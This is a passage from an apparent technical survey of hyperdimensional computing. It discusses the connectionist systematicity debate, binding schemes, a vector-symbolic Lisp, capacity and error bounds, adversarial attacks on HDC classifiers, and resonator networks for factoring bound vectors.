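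Another of their objections was that connectionism permits systematicity without requiring it. Smolensky, they said, could just as easily wire a network that can represent "a loves b" only if it can represent some unrelated statement. Guarini replied that this is true of networks in general but not of an architecture that binds every filler to every role by the same operation. Tetzlaff sided with the critics, arguing that constituents explain systematicity only if they are joined end to end like words. But the classical explanation rests on an assumption similar to Guarini's. Fodor and Pylyshyn derive both sentences about John and the girl from a grammar rule that allows any noun phrase on either side of the verb. A grammar with one class of nouns for subjects and another for objects would still be classical but not systematic.

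The charge of mere implementation is harder to dismiss. Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, observed that Smolensky's vectors encode classical trees, but denied that they solve the problem. By Guarini's strict definition, a system implements a symbolic theory only if the theory accounts completely and precisely for the system's behaviour. Hyperdimensional systems fall slightly short of this. A symbolic description predicts their results as long as cleanup succeeds, but the errors depend on the vectors. In Plate's simulation, Mark only narrowly beat Paul, partly because the vectors for people shared features. A purely symbolic description would not explain why Paul was the closest rival. These systems do have the structure that Fodor and Pylyshyn found missing, but whether they count as an alternative to the classical view or a version of it depends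 largely on how strictly one defines implementation.

Philosophers did not settle the matter. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists several models that supposedly met the challenge and finds it generally unclear whether they did. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails but that their conclusion survives the proposed counterexamples, including Smolensky's. In *Systematicity redux*, McLaughlin (2009) still presented connectionists with the same dilemma. More recently, the debate has shifted towards behaviour. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) describes a proliferation of benchmarks and architectures, many presented as responses to the 1988 challenge. But a high benchmark score does not reveal what kind of representation produced it, so other researchers have looked for roles and fillers inside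 trained networks.

### Jackendoff's four challenges

In 2002 Jackendoff posed four language-based challenges to theorists of the brain. Gayler answered them a year later using the algebra of the multiply-add-permute scheme (MAP), without running simulations.

The first challenge is that a sentence contains so many bindings. Gayler answered that multiplication binds any two vectors in one pass, however unfamiliar the combination. This makes it easy to build a system that fills a fixed template, like the language recogniser in Schlegel and colleagues' comparison. But a listener has to work out from the words which structure to build, and Gayler acknowledged that no existing architecture could do this.

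Jackendoff called the second challenge "the problem of 2": how can a system represent two stars at once? Adding the vector for star to itself only makes it longer. Binding each star to its size works for a little star and a big star, but not for a little star and a red star:

little ∘ star + red ∘ star = (little + red) ∘ star

A single star that is both little and red gets the same vector. Gayler's solution is to bundle each object's role–filler pairs into a vector c and then bind c to a permuted copy of itself, which serves as a label for the object. If c contains two pairs, p and q, the result is

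ρ(c) ∘ c = ρ(p) ∘ p + ρ(p) ∘ q + ρ(q) ∘ p + ρ(q) ∘ q

Unbinding ρ(q) gives p + q plus noise, so a partial description retrieves the rest. If q is size ∘ little, the program gets the description of the little star without the red one. But the number of terms is the square of the number of pairs, so an object with ten pairs produces a hundred terms. Two objects with identical descriptions still get the same vector, which Gayler considered reasonable.

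The third challenge is variables, because a grammar rule has to apply to words that nobody has used with it before. In MAP, binding x to b creates a vector that substitutes b for x, since (x ∘ b) ∘ (x ∘ y) = b ∘ y. This vector replaces x in every term of a sum at once, but it turns any term without x into noise. For example, w ∘ z becomes x ∘ b ∘ w ∘ z. Grammatical variables also have types, so a slot may accept only nouns. Gayler suggested that fragments of structure could carry these restrictions, but gave no worked example.

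The fourth challenge is that people seem to use the same structures in working memory and long-term memory, and can learn them from a single exposure. Conventional networks represent current items as vectors of activity and lasting knowledge as matrices of connection strengths, so an item cannot move unchanged from one to the other. Gayler proposed using vectors of the same length for both, and storing a new item by adding its vector to the sum of those already stored.

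The version of Lisp built from hypervectors, published in October 2025, implements parts of the last three answers. It distinguishes repeated symbols by their positions in a list, substitutes values for variables, and stores new expressions in one step. But it substitutes by rebuilding an expression symbol by symbol rather than by Gayler's single multiplication, and its long-term store is an ordinary lookup table. Programmers also supply the expressions with their structure already marked, so the system does not show how a listener could build that structure from a sentence.

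### Should a filler look the same in every role?

The psychologists John Hummel and Keith Holyoak objected to this kind of binding on other grounds. People recognise Jack as the same man whether he loves someone or someone loves him, so Jack's representation should not depend on his role. Tensor products violate this requirement, known as role–filler independence. If f and g are fillers and r and s are roles, the tables for f ⊗ r and g ⊗ s have the entries fⱼrₖ and gⱼsₖ. Their dot product is

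Σⱼₖ fⱼrₖgⱼsₖ = (Σⱼ fⱼgⱼ)(Σₖ rₖsₖ)

For vectors of length 1, the similarity of two bound pairs is therefore the similarity of the fillers times the similarity of the roles. For Jack in two orthogonal roles, this is 1 × 0 = 0, so Jack as lover is no more similar to Jack as beloved than to Jill as beloved. Fodor and Pylyshyn had made a similar complaint about an earlier proposal by Hinton that used indivisible features such as "John-agent" and "John-patient". Unlike those features, a bound pair at least allows its filler to be recovered.

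The same formula can understate similarity when two different fillers share a role. *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems* gives the example of "fuzzy cactus" and "fuzzy penguin". If the vectors for cactus and penguin are unrelated, so are the two bound pairs, even though both things are fuzzy. In two behavioural experiments, people judged things with the same role to be similar even if they had judged them dissimilar in isolation.

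Hummel and Holyoak's own model, LISA, binds by timing. The units for Jack fire together with those for the lover role, and then the units for Jill fire with those for the beloved role. The same units represent Jack in either role, so he stays fully recognisable. But only a few groups can take turns before their firing overlaps, which Hummel and Holyoak connected to the limits of human working memory. LISA also cannot store timing in long-term memory, so there it uses dedicated units for combinations of roles and fillers. It therefore needs two formats, the mismatch in Jackendoff's fourth challenge.

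Defenders of bound vectors can reply that a system could unbind the vectors before comparing them. Unbinding each role returns the same vector for Jack. The experiments therefore count against tensor products only if people compare the bound pairs directly, which similarity judgements alone cannot establish.

Designers can also build in the missing similarity. In a fixed-length scheme, they can represent each pair as f + r + f ∘ r. The vectors for Jack in two unrelated roles then share one of their three terms and have a cosine of about one third, as do those for the fuzzy cactus and the fuzzy penguin, but the extra terms add crosstalk. Designers can instead give the two roles a cosine of 0.5, which makes Jack's similarity across them 0.5 as well. But a query for the lover in "Jack loves Jill" then returns Jack plus a half-strength copy of Jill, so making fillers recognisable across roles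 makes it harder to tell which filler has which role.

### What the vector-symbolic Lisp shows

Lisp's functions are lists, just like its data, so a Lisp program can build and run other programs. *Hey Pentti, We Did It!* defines vector versions of the five elementary functions of an early Lisp, which build a pair, return its left member, return its right member, test whether two symbols are the same, and test whether an expression is a single symbol. The paper adds conditionals, named definitions and lambda expressions, Lisp's way of writing functions. The test for sameness returns a blend, sim(a, b) T + (1 − sim(a, b)) F, where sim is the similarity and T and F are the vectors for true and false. Identical symbols give T and unrelated ones give nearly pure F. A conditional then uses thresholds to choose a branch.

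Much of the information is stored outside the vector that a program is working on. A cleanup memory holds the members of every pair, and a second memory holds the definitions of named functions. The vector for a long list therefore works like a pointer, with enough information to find its two members in the cleanup memory but not to reconstruct everything inside them. A vector of fixed length and finite precision has finitely many possible states, so it could not distinguish infinitely many expressions by itself. The cleanup memory can keep growing, like the tape of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer with unlimited memory. Hanley, Tomkins-Flanagan and Kelly (2025), in *Hey Pentti, We Did (More of) It!*, state that the encoding is as expressive as a Turing machine when paired with a memory system.

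The original paper uses category theory to argue that its system is fully general, but the argument is invalid. It assumes that any "Cartesian closed" system is Turing-complete, meaning able to compute whatever a Turing machine can. Roughly, a Cartesian closed system can pair any two objects, treat functions as objects and apply them. The simply typed lambda calculus has these properties, but all its programs halt, so it cannot compute everything a Turing machine can. The better evidence is that the vector system can run Lisp functions that call themselves, provided the table can grow without limit and cleanup never fails. The paper gives no error rates, so it is unclear how long a real program could run before a wrong retrieval.

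The first version was also very slow at arithmetic. It represented a number n as an empty list nested n levels deep, so adding two numbers took many memory lookups. Hanley and colleagues instead encode a number by its remainders. With the divisors 3 and 5, 7 has the remainders 1 and 2, and 4 has the remainders 1 and 4. Adding the remainders for each divisor, and wrapping around when the sum reaches the divisor, gives 2 and 1, the remainders of 11. The vectors store remainders as angles, so one component-wise multiplication adds any two numbers within the system's range.

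That range is limited because the codes repeat every 15 numbers, the product of the divisors. Division is also modular, so 7 divided by 2 gives 11, because 2 × 11 = 22, which has the same remainders as 7. Hanley and colleagues moved conditional evaluation back into conventional code to make the program more readable and efficient.

In 1988 neither side doubted that networks could in principle compute what symbol systems compute. Fodor and Pylyshyn quote Rumelhart and McClelland's remark that simple threshold units can carry out all the operations needed for a Turing machine, apart from its unlimited memory. The Lisp does this concretely with bound vectors, but Lisp is a classical symbol system, so Fodor and Pylyshyn could call the result an implementation of one. The Lisp's productivity comes from a table that can grow without any change to the rest of the system, which is the kind of memory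 they said connectionist networks could not have.

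## How much can one vector hold, and what makes recall fail?

In the Lisp built from hypervectors, each vector needs to hold at most three terms, because the cleanup memory stores everything else. But records, scenes and sequences often sum dozens of items into one vector, and each item adds crosstalk when a program reads out another. Whether cleanup still finds the right entry depends on the number of vector components D, the number of summed items n, and the number of codebook entries N.

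### Signal and crosstalk in a sum

Suppose a program adds n random vectors of +1 and −1 to get S = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ, then takes the dot product of S with every codebook entry. The score of the stored item x₁ is

x₁ · S = x₁ · x₁ + x₁ · x₂ + … + x₁ · xₙ

The first term is exactly D. Each of the other n − 1 terms is the dot product of two unrelated vectors, with mean 0 and variance D. A stored item therefore scores D on average, with variance (n − 1)D. For an entry y that is not in the sum, all n terms are dot products of unrelated vectors, so its score has mean 0 and variance nD.

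Cleanup makes a mistake when y scores higher than x₁. The two scores are uncorrelated, so their difference has mean D and variance (n − 1)D + nD = (2n − 1)D. Measured in standard deviations, the gap between them is

gap = D / √((2n − 1)D) = √(D / (2n − 1))

Since each score adds up many coin tosses, the difference roughly follows a normal distribution. The chance that one particular absent entry wins is then at most ½e^(−gap²/2). The chance that any of them wins is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, which gives

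P(error) ≤ (N/2) e^(−D/(2(2n − 1)))

If a vector stores 100 items from a codebook of 1,000 entries, 900 entries are absent. With 10,000 components, the gap is about 7.1, and the chance that any of the absent entries outscores a given stored item is less than one in a billion. With 1,000 components, the gap is only about 2.2. Each absent entry has a 1.2 percent chance of outscoring a given stored item, so on average about 11 of the 900 do.

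Solving the bound for D gives the length that keeps the error below a chosen level ε:

D ≥ 2(2n − 1) ln(N/(2ε))

For the same 100 items and 1,000 codebook entries, keeping the error to 1 percent requires at most about 4,300 components. Doubling the number of items roughly doubles this length, while doubling the size of the codebook adds only about 280 components.

The result is nearly the same for bound pairs. In the multiply-add-permute scheme (MAP), unbinding a role returns its filler exactly and turns the other n − 1 pairs into unrelated vectors, so the gaps are again 7.1 and 2.2. However, only one entry is now correct, and any of the other 999, including the fillers of the other roles, can be mistaken for it. In holographic reduced representations (HRR), decoding a pair adds about as much noise as one more item in the sum would. These figures also assume that the program has the role's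 vector. Recovering the parts of a product when all of them are unknown is harder and has lower limits.

### What clipping the sum costs

Du and colleagues note that storing sums in full takes considerably more memory and computation. Binary systems therefore usually clip each component back to +1 or −1, as MAP-B does.

A clipped component records only the majority vote of n signs. One item's vote changes the result only when the other votes are tied or nearly tied, which has a probability of about √(2/(πn)), or 0.8/√n. This is also the cosine between the item and the clipped sum, compared with 1/√n without clipping. For 100 items, clipping lowers the cosine from 0.10 to 0.08 and, with 10,000 components, reduces the gap from 7.1 to 5.6. Restoring the gap takes π/2 (about 1.57) times as many components.

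This loss applies to a program that clips once, after adding all the vectors. Clipping after every addition loses far more. Clarkson and colleagues prove that after r vectors are added this way, each component of the first vector matches the result with probability 1/2 + 1/2^r. With ten vectors, the cosine between the first vector and the result is about 0.002, compared with 0.25 for a single clip at the end. Even with 10,000 components, 0.002 is well below the chance similarity of unrelated vectors.

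A program can also limit each component of the sum to a wider range. Thomas, Dasgupta and Rosing (2020), in *A Theoretical Perspective on Hyperdimensional Computing*, point out that the loss is negligible if the limit is a suitable multiple of √n. If 100 vectors of signs are added, the components of the sum have a typical size of 10, so limiting them to between −30 and 30 changes very few of them. Each component then fits in five bits instead of seven.

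### Formal guarantees

Clarkson and colleagues prove how long the vectors need to be for several tasks. Their bounds assume that the symbols have independent random vectors. In each bound, δ is the probability of failure that the designer will accept. The bounds leave out constant factors, so they describe how the length grows but not the exact number of components needed.

| Task | Sufficient length, up to a constant factor | Further conditions |
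|---|---|---|
| Test which symbols are in a sum | n log(N/δ) | none |
| The same, with a clipped sum | n log(N/δ) | the program clips once |
| Test which key–value pairs are in a clipped sum | n log(N/δ) | keys and values are separate symbols, and each key occurs once |
| Test which symbols are at each position in a clipped sequence | L n log(LN/δ) | L positions, n items in total, rotations mark the positions |

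The extra factor of L for sequences may reflect the method of proof more than a real limit. Rotated copies of a vector are not fully independent, so the proof divides the components into groups within which they are. Simulations that use permutations to mark positions do not show this extra factor.

Reusing symbols across pairs creates a similar complication. In a graph encoded as the sum of its edges, (a ∘ b) ∘ (b ∘ c) equals a ∘ c in MAP, so the vectors for the three edges of a triangle are not independent. Clarkson and colleagues still bound the error in the length of such a sum, but the logarithm in their bound is cubed. For bindings of k symbols, the logarithm is raised to the power k + 1, and a constant factor also grows rapidly with k.

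A codebook is μ-incoherent if no two of its vectors have a dot product larger than μ times the squared length of the shortest vector. Thomas and colleagues show that if μ is less than 1/(2n), a program that accepts every entry scoring at least half that squared length will recover every set of up to n items without error. Their proof adds up the worst possible crosstalk, so it also works for vectors that weren't drawn at random.

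Guaranteeing recall for every set at once requires vectors this incoherent, and random vectors need a length proportional to n² to achieve that. For 100 items from a codebook of 1,000, with a 1 percent chance of failure, the formulas give about 1.5 million components. Thomas and colleagues also prove a weaker guarantee for a single set chosen without knowledge of the random vectors. It needs a length proportional to n, or about 9,800 components in this example. The weaker guarantee is enough for ordinary data, but not when someone can search for the worst combination of items.

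### Predicting the accuracy of recall

A bound can show that recall will work but not how often it fails when the vectors are too short. Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2018), in *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks*, derived the accuracy itself. In the notation used here, the chance of choosing the right entry is

P(correct) = ∫ φ(h) Φ(h + q)^(N − 1) dh, with q = √(D/n)

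Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(x) is the probability of a value below x. h is the random deviation in the right entry's score. Φ(h + q) is the chance that one wrong entry scores lower than the right one, and raising it to the power N − 1 gives the chance that all the wrong entries do.

With 100 pairs and 1,000 codebook entries, the formula gives an accuracy of about 47 percent at 1,000 components and 99 percent at about 3,300. The simpler bound's 4,300 is only about 30 percent higher.

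The theory assumes that the components of all symbol vectors are drawn independently from the same distribution. Binding must preserve their mean and variance, and the keys for different positions must behave as if independent. The vectors must also be long enough for the normal approximation to hold, and the short form of the formula assumes that n is large. Under these conditions, the type of vector hardly matters. In simulations of sequence recall, mostly with an alphabet of 27 symbols, the theory matched the results for MAP-style vectors, HRR, Fourier holographic reduced representations (FHRR) and binding with random matrices.

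Frady and colleagues also calculated how much information a program can recover. The maximum is nearly 0.4 bits per component for 27 symbols and slightly above 0.5 for large alphabets. At the load that gives this maximum, some of the recalled symbols are wrong. If nearly every answer must be right, a program can recover only about 0.27 bits per component with 27 symbols.

Adding items to a sum indefinitely would eventually overload it. One remedy is to multiply the old sum by a number λ slightly below 1 before adding each new item, so that older items fade. An item added K steps ago then has q = λᴷ√(D(1 − λ²)). With 10,000 components, λ = 0.99 and 1,000 codebook entries, accuracy is about 96 percent for an item added 100 steps ago and 10 percent for one added 200 steps ago. Limiting the size of the components at each step has nearly the same effect, which explains why repeated clipping, an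 extreme form of this forgetting, damages recall.

### Which scheme holds the most?

To measure capacity, Schlegel and colleagues created a database of 1,000 random vectors for each scheme, bundled 2 to 50 of them, and checked whether the database entries most similar to the bundle were the ones they had bundled. They varied the vector length from 4 to 1,156 components and ran each test ten times. In a second experiment, they bundled bound pairs and tried to recover every role and filler.

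The table shows the lengths at which recall of 15 vectors or 15 pairs became essentially perfect. The last column converts the lengths for pairs into memory, assuming 32 bits for a real number or an angle, 4 bits for a sum of 15 signs, and 1 bit for a binary component.

| Scheme | Components for 15 vectors | Components for 15 pairs | Bits for 15 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHRR | 330 | 340 | 10,880 |
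| Sparse binary, shifted block by block | 320 | 410 | 410 |
| MAP-I (unclipped sums) | 470 | 490 | 1,960 |
| HRR | 510 | 520 | 16,640 |
| Matrix binding, approximate inverse | 510 | 550 | 17,600 |
| Matrix binding, exact inverse | 510 | 570 | 18,240 |
| Sparse binary, shifted as a whole | 320 | 570 | 570 |
| MAP with real numbers | 640 | 620 | 19,840 |
| Binary spatter codes | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| MAP-B (clipped sums) | 790 | 780 | 780 |

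The results fit the theory well. MAP-B needed 1.7 times as many components as MAP-I to bundle 15 vectors, close to the predicted 1.57. Binding made little difference to most schemes, but it increased the number of components needed by the sparse ones by 28 and 78 percent. In a separate test with ten bundled vectors, the number of components needed grew only logarithmically with database size in every scheme.

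The ranking by bits is almost completely different from the ranking by components. FHRR needs the fewest components for pairs, but over 14 times as much memory as binary spatter codes. Its lead in components also depends partly on how they are counted. When Frady and colleagues count the real and imaginary parts of each complex component as two numbers, FHRR follows the same accuracy curve as the other schemes.

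The sparse schemes need the least memory in this comparison, but none of the schemes stores data compactly. An ordinary list of 30 database positions, at ten bits each, would hold the same 15 pairs in 300 bits.

A system also has to store the codebook, which usually takes far more memory than one bundle. The basic vectors in MAP-I and MAP-B both use one bit per component, but MAP-B needs 780 components where MAP-I needs 490, so 1,000 entries take 780,000 bits in MAP-B and 490,000 in MAP-I. Clipping saves memory when a system stores many bundles, but it can increase total memory use when the system stores one bundle and a large codebook.

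Assuming 32 bits per angle understates FHRR's yield per bit if coarser angles work almost as well. Angioli, Kymn and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hyperdimensional Computing with Modular Composite Representations*, tested a scheme that rounds each angle to one of 4, 8 or 16 positions, which takes two, three or four bits. They used vectors of 500 components to store sequences of 10 to 400 symbols, with codebooks of 5, 15 and 100 entries. The rounded angles were on average 25.5 percent more accurate than binary spatter codes and 7.6 percent more accurate than 32-bit MAP sums. Full-precision FHRR was slightly more accurate than the rounded angles, but its 128 bits per component gave it the lowest yield per bit. The rounded angles had the highest yield per bit in every setting.

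Across 123 tabular datasets, the rounded four-bit angles also classified data 4.84 percent more accurately on average than binary vectors when both had 1,024 components. With only 64 components, which take a quarter of the binary vectors' memory, the angles were still 1.14 percent more accurate. A few bits per component therefore seem a better use of memory than one bit or 32, provided the hardware can add angles efficiently.

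### Flipped bits and unreliable hardware

The more pairs a hypervector stores, the less damage it tolerates. Frady and colleagues show that if each component flips its sign with probability p during readout, q falls to √(D(1 − 2p)²/(n + 2p)). With 100 pairs, 10,000 components and 1,000 codebook entries, flipping 10 percent of the signs causes fewer than one error in 100,000 queries, while flipping 25 percent makes about 5 percent of the answers wrong.

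In Kanerva's example, a single stored vector remains easy to recognise after a third of its bits have flipped. The same damage to this bundle of 100 pairs would make roughly half of the answers wrong. Crosstalk and hardware faults both reduce the same margin for error, so a designer who plans to use cheap circuits has to store fewer pairs than the vector could otherwise hold.

Random noise in the components has a similar effect. If each addition introduces noise with the same variance as a symbol vector's components, the vector can hold only half as many items at the same accuracy. Du and colleagues note that because hypervectors tolerate errors, hardware for them can run on little energy even when signals are weak compared with the noise. That makes analogue circuits attractive, since they are efficient but imprecise.

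The formulas assume that faults affect components independently. Drift in a circuit that many components share would violate this assumption, and longer vectors would not average out the resulting errors. Cleanup is also less tolerant of faults than the vectors it compares, because an ordinary computer represents the chosen entry as a short index, and one flipped bit in that index selects a different symbol.

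### Related vectors and unequal weights

Longer vectors reduce chance similarities but not real ones. Suppose a learned codebook gives "dog", "fox", "coyote" and "wolf" vectors with a cosine of 0.5 to one another, while "spoon" is unrelated to all of them. If a program bundles dog, fox, coyote and spoon, spoon scores about D, the number of dimensions. Wolf is not in the bundle, but dog, fox and coyote each add 0.5D to its score. Its total of 1.5D outranks spoon however large D is.

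Binding each item to its own random role removes this problem, because the other pairs then become noise even if their fillers are related. For key–value pairs, *Linear Codes for Hyperdimensional Computing* (2024) restates Thomas and colleagues' condition that no value may closely resemble a value bound to a key.

Similar fillers are even harder to tell apart. If the right filler and a wrong one have a cosine of c, the gap between their scores is approximately √(D(1 − c)/(2n)). With a cosine of 0.8, as in the earlier example of dog and wolf, the vectors must be five times as long to separate the two as reliably as unrelated fillers. Designers who build in similarity to help a system generalise therefore reduce its capacity.

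Even when all the vectors are random, a sum can obscure items of one kind if another kind far outnumbers them. *Designing vector-symbolic architectures for biomedical applications* (Cumbo, Chicco and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient record with 50 laboratory results and one diagnosis. The laboratory results dominate the sum, so a search for similar patients effectively ignores the diagnosis. Two patients who share only their diagnosis would have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

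Cumbo and colleagues recommend adding up each category separately, scaling each total to length 1, and then adding the scaled totals. The same two patients would then have a cosine of 0.5, but recovering a laboratory result as reliably as before would take about twice as many components.

### Adversarial inputs

Adversarial noise can do more damage than random noise of the same length because an adversary can put all of it in one direction. Random noise spreads over thousands of directions, so very little of it points towards any particular codebook entry. Subtracting half of a stored vector from a bundle, for example, brings that item's score down to Thomas and colleagues' threshold. Under their bounds, a program with 10,000 components, 1,000 entries and a 1 percent chance of failure can tolerate random noise about 20 times as long as the noise an adversary would need to make recall fail.

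Yang and Ren (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Brain-Inspired Hyperdimensional Computing-Based Classifiers*, attacked a system that recognises handwritten digits. To encode an image, the system binds a vector for each of the 784 pixel positions to a vector for that pixel's brightness, adds the results and clips the sum. It adds the vectors of each digit's training images to form a class vector, then assigns a new image to the class whose vector is nearest.

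The attacker could submit altered images and see the predicted digit and the distances to the classes, but did not know the vectors. To find small changes that would cause a mistake, the attacker used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and modifies the most promising candidates. The attack fooled the classifier 78 percent of the time when the system always broke ties in the same direction, sometimes by changing only nine pixels.

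Yang and Ren stress that tolerance of hardware errors does not imply tolerance of adversarial inputs. The attack changes the input image and leaves the hypervectors intact, so the system accurately encodes the altered image. Most digit images also share a large black background, which probably makes the class vectors similar and leaves little margin between them. Yang and Ren propose two defences, training on adversarial images and retraining the classifier.

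Newer results on a different task are more encouraging. In *Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (2026), software agents exchange hyperdimensional messages, and an attacker alters them in the most harmful direction. The system was almost optimally robust in two settings, though its performance fluctuated slightly under a five-step attack. The paper attributes this weakness to the network that maps the messages, which lets the attacker calculate harmful changes directly. Long vectors alone do not provide security, because their tolerance of random noise does not stop an attacker who can find the right direction.

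### When a wrong answer looks right

As a bundle fills up, the similarity between a decoded vector and the right answer falls gradually. The accuracy of cleanup stays nearly perfect for a while and then drops quickly. The following figures come from Frady and colleagues' formula, for pairs stored in 1,000 components with a codebook of 1,000 entries:

| Pairs in the sum | Cosine with the right answer | Correct answers after cleanup |
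|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | over 99.9% |
| 30 | 0.18 | 99% |
| 40 | 0.16 | 95% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 47% |
| 200 | 0.07 | 17% |

Recall can therefore succeed even when the cosine is low. In *Holographic Invariant Storage* (2026), similarity fell below 0.38 once a bundle contained more than five pairs and a noise vector. The decoded vector was then too noisy to use directly, but comparing it with a codebook still recovered the right item with high probability.

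When cleanup fails, it returns the wrong codebook vector, which looks just like a correct answer because it carries no trace of the noise that caused the mistake. This matters most in long computations, such as repeatedly predicting the next state of an environment, where one wrong symbol can affect every later step.

A program can refuse to answer when the best score is below a threshold. This works well when the bundle has capacity to spare. With 100 pairs and 10,000 components, the right filler scores about 10,000, while the scores of wrong entries have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,000. A threshold of 5,000 accepts nearly every right answer. When the queried role is not in the record, at least one entry passes the threshold in only about three of every 10,000 queries.

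The same threshold method helps little when a vector is overloaded. With 1,000 components, the right filler scores about 1,000 on average, but so does the best of the 999 wrong entries. To keep false answers about a missing role down to 1 percent, the program would have to set the threshold near 1,350, and it would then reject about 87 percent of the right answers. Frady and colleagues analyse this trade-off between missed items and false alarms. Changing the threshold can shift the trade-off but not remove it. A threshold also doesn't catch errors such as wolf outranking spoon, or an adversarial image that is closer to the wrong class.

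A program can detect overload more directly if it has not clipped the sum. Thomas and colleagues show that dividing the squared length of a bundle by that of one item estimates how many items the bundle contains. For 100 random items in 1,000 components, the estimate is typically within about five of the true number. The program can then compare n with D and N before it accepts an answer. The estimate only works if the items are unrelated and have equal weight. Clipping removes this information because every clipped vector has the same length.

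## How can a bound vector be taken apart when none of its parts is known?

To read a filler out of a record, a program needs the vector for its role, but sometimes it has only the product. Suppose red ∘ circle ∘ left represents a red circle on the left of an image, and the program knows which colours, shapes and positions are possible but not which ones the image contains. Cleanup doesn't help, because the product resembles none of its factors. The program could compare the vector with every possible product, but three codebooks of 100 entries give a million combinations, and a fourth raises this to 100 million. Kent, Frady and colleagues (2019), in *Resonator Networks outperform optimization methods at solving high-dimensional vector factorization*, calculate that storing all 100 million products would take about 125 gigabytes at 10,000 bits each.

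Trees raise the same problem. Frady, Kent and colleagues (2020), in *Resonator networks for factoring distributed representations of data structures*, bind each leaf of a small tree to the turns that lead to it, as in c ∘ right ∘ ρ(right) ∘ ρ²(left), and add up the results. Unbinding a path from this sum gives the leaf at its end, but unbinding a leaf gives the product of the turns in its path, and the individual turns are still unknown. Earlier systems mostly kept structures shallow to avoid this problem, or tested every combination.

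### The resonator network

Frady, Kent and colleagues solve the problem with a resonator network, which keeps a guess for each factor and uses the other guesses to improve it. Suppose s = x ∘ y ∘ z in MAP, where each factor comes from its own codebook. The program works as follows:

1. It starts each guess as a bundle of all the entries in that factor's codebook, clipped to +1 and −1.
2. It unbinds the current guesses for y and z from s, which leaves a noisy version of x.
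3. It takes the dot product of this noisy vector with every entry in the codebook for x.
4. It adds up the entries, each multiplied by its score, and clips the sum. The result is the new guess for x.
5. It updates y and z in the same way and repeats the cycle until the guesses stop changing. Ordinary cleanup then turns each guess into a codebook entry.

If the columns of a matrix X are the codebook entries for x, one update is

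x̂ ← sgn(X Xᵀ(s ∘ ŷ ∘ ẑ))

where hats mark the guesses and sgn keeps only the sign of each component. Multiplying by Xᵀ gives the scores, and multiplying by X gives the weighted sum. Unlike cleanup, this step does not commit to the best entry. A candidate with a middling score stays in the guess at a middling weight.

Binding distributes over addition, so binding a bundle of 100 candidates for y to a bundle of 100 candidates for z gives a bundle of all 10,000 pairs. Clipping makes this approximate, but the program still tests many pairs at once. One cycle through three codebooks of 100 entries takes 300 dot products, and the weighted sums take about as much work.

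### A worked example with nine components

The following codebooks allow only nine combinations, few enough to test one by one, but they show how the guesses correct each other.

| Symbol | Vector |
|---|---|
| red | (−1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1) |
| green | (1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1) |
| blue | (−1, −1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, 1, −1) |
| circle | (1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1) |
| square | (−1, 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1) |
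| star | (−1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1) |

The program receives s = (1, 1, −1, −1, −1, −1, 1, −1, 1), which is green ∘ circle. Its first guess for the shape is the clipped bundle of all three shapes, (−1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, −1). Unbinding this from s gives (−1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1), which scores 5 with green, 5 with red and 1 with blue. Green and red are tied, so the new guess for the colour is a blend, the clipped sum of 5 × green, 5 × red and 1 × blue: (−1, −1, 1, −1, −1, 1, 1, 1, −1).

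Unbinding the blend from s gives a vector that scores 5 with circle and 1 with each of the other shapes. The sum of the shape vectors, weighted by these scores and then clipped, is exactly the vector for circle. On the second cycle, the program unbinds circle from s and gets exactly the vector for green, which scores 9 with green and 1 with each of red and blue. Further updates don't change either estimate.

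Larger problems begin with far less information. With 100 entries per codebook, each starting bundle has a cosine of only about 0.08 with the right entry. Unbinding two such bundles leaves a cosine of about 0.006 with the right third factor. Chance similarities are about four times larger than that at 1,700 components, roughly the length needed for a million combinations. Frady, Kent and colleagues found that the guesses jump around chaotically at first and then settle almost simultaneously.

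### How many combinations can it search?

Kent and colleagues measured capacity as the largest number of combinations at which the network finds at least 99 percent of the factors. They used random codebooks and limited the number of cycles to a thousandth of the number of combinations. Capacity grew with the square of the number of components, so doubling the length of long vectors roughly quadruples the number of searchable combinations. At 10,000 components, their fitted curves give about 26 million combinations for two factors, 166 million for three and 36 million for seven. The curves summarise simulations, and nobody has derived the quadratic growth from theory. Capacity can fall well below the curves when one codebook is 10 or 20 times the size of another.

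Kent and colleagues compared the resonator network with six optimisation methods, which also blend candidates but adjust the weights to reduce an explicit measure of error. These included alternating least squares, which finds the best weights for one factor while holding the others fixed, and several methods that follow the gradient of the error. The resonator network's capacity was about 100 times higher, even though the other methods had no limit on cycles. In one test with 1,500 components and three codebooks of 40 entries, the resonator network solved every problem and the other methods solved about 70 percent.

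The optimisation methods always converge, but often to a wrong answer. Kent and colleagues estimate that under one of them, projected gradient descent, a randomly chosen wrong combination is stable with probability 1/M, where M is the number of combinations. For a resonator network with F factors, they estimate a probability of 1/2^(DF), which is extremely small. A resonator network therefore rarely gets stuck at a wrong combination, but it has no error measure that falls at every step, so it is not guaranteed to converge.

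### How the search fails

Kent and colleagues found that with few enough combinations, almost every run converges to the right factors. With more, a growing share of runs wander without settling, but those that settle are still right. With far too many, the network again settles or falls into a cycle, repeating the same sequence of guesses, but the answers are wrong. Cycles are most common with two factors.

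*Coupled Inference in Diffusion Models for Semantic Decomposition* (2026) treats a resonator network as several linked Hopfield networks, one for each codebook. A Hopfield network stores patterns as stable states, and with D units it can hold about 0.138D random patterns. Kent and colleagues show that errors spread between the linked networks, which makes the right answer less stable than in a single Hopfield network once a codebook has more than about 0.056D entries. A variant that corrects for overlaps between codebook entries always keeps the right answer stable, but the search may still fail to find it.

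A wandering search is easier to detect than a failed cleanup, which returns a normal-looking codebook entry. The program can also multiply its final factors and compare the product with s. If s is exact, the right factors reproduce it exactly. This check can't detect a pair of reversed signs, since reversing the signs of two factors leaves their product unchanged. Kent and colleagues therefore ignore the sign of the similarity during the final cleanup.

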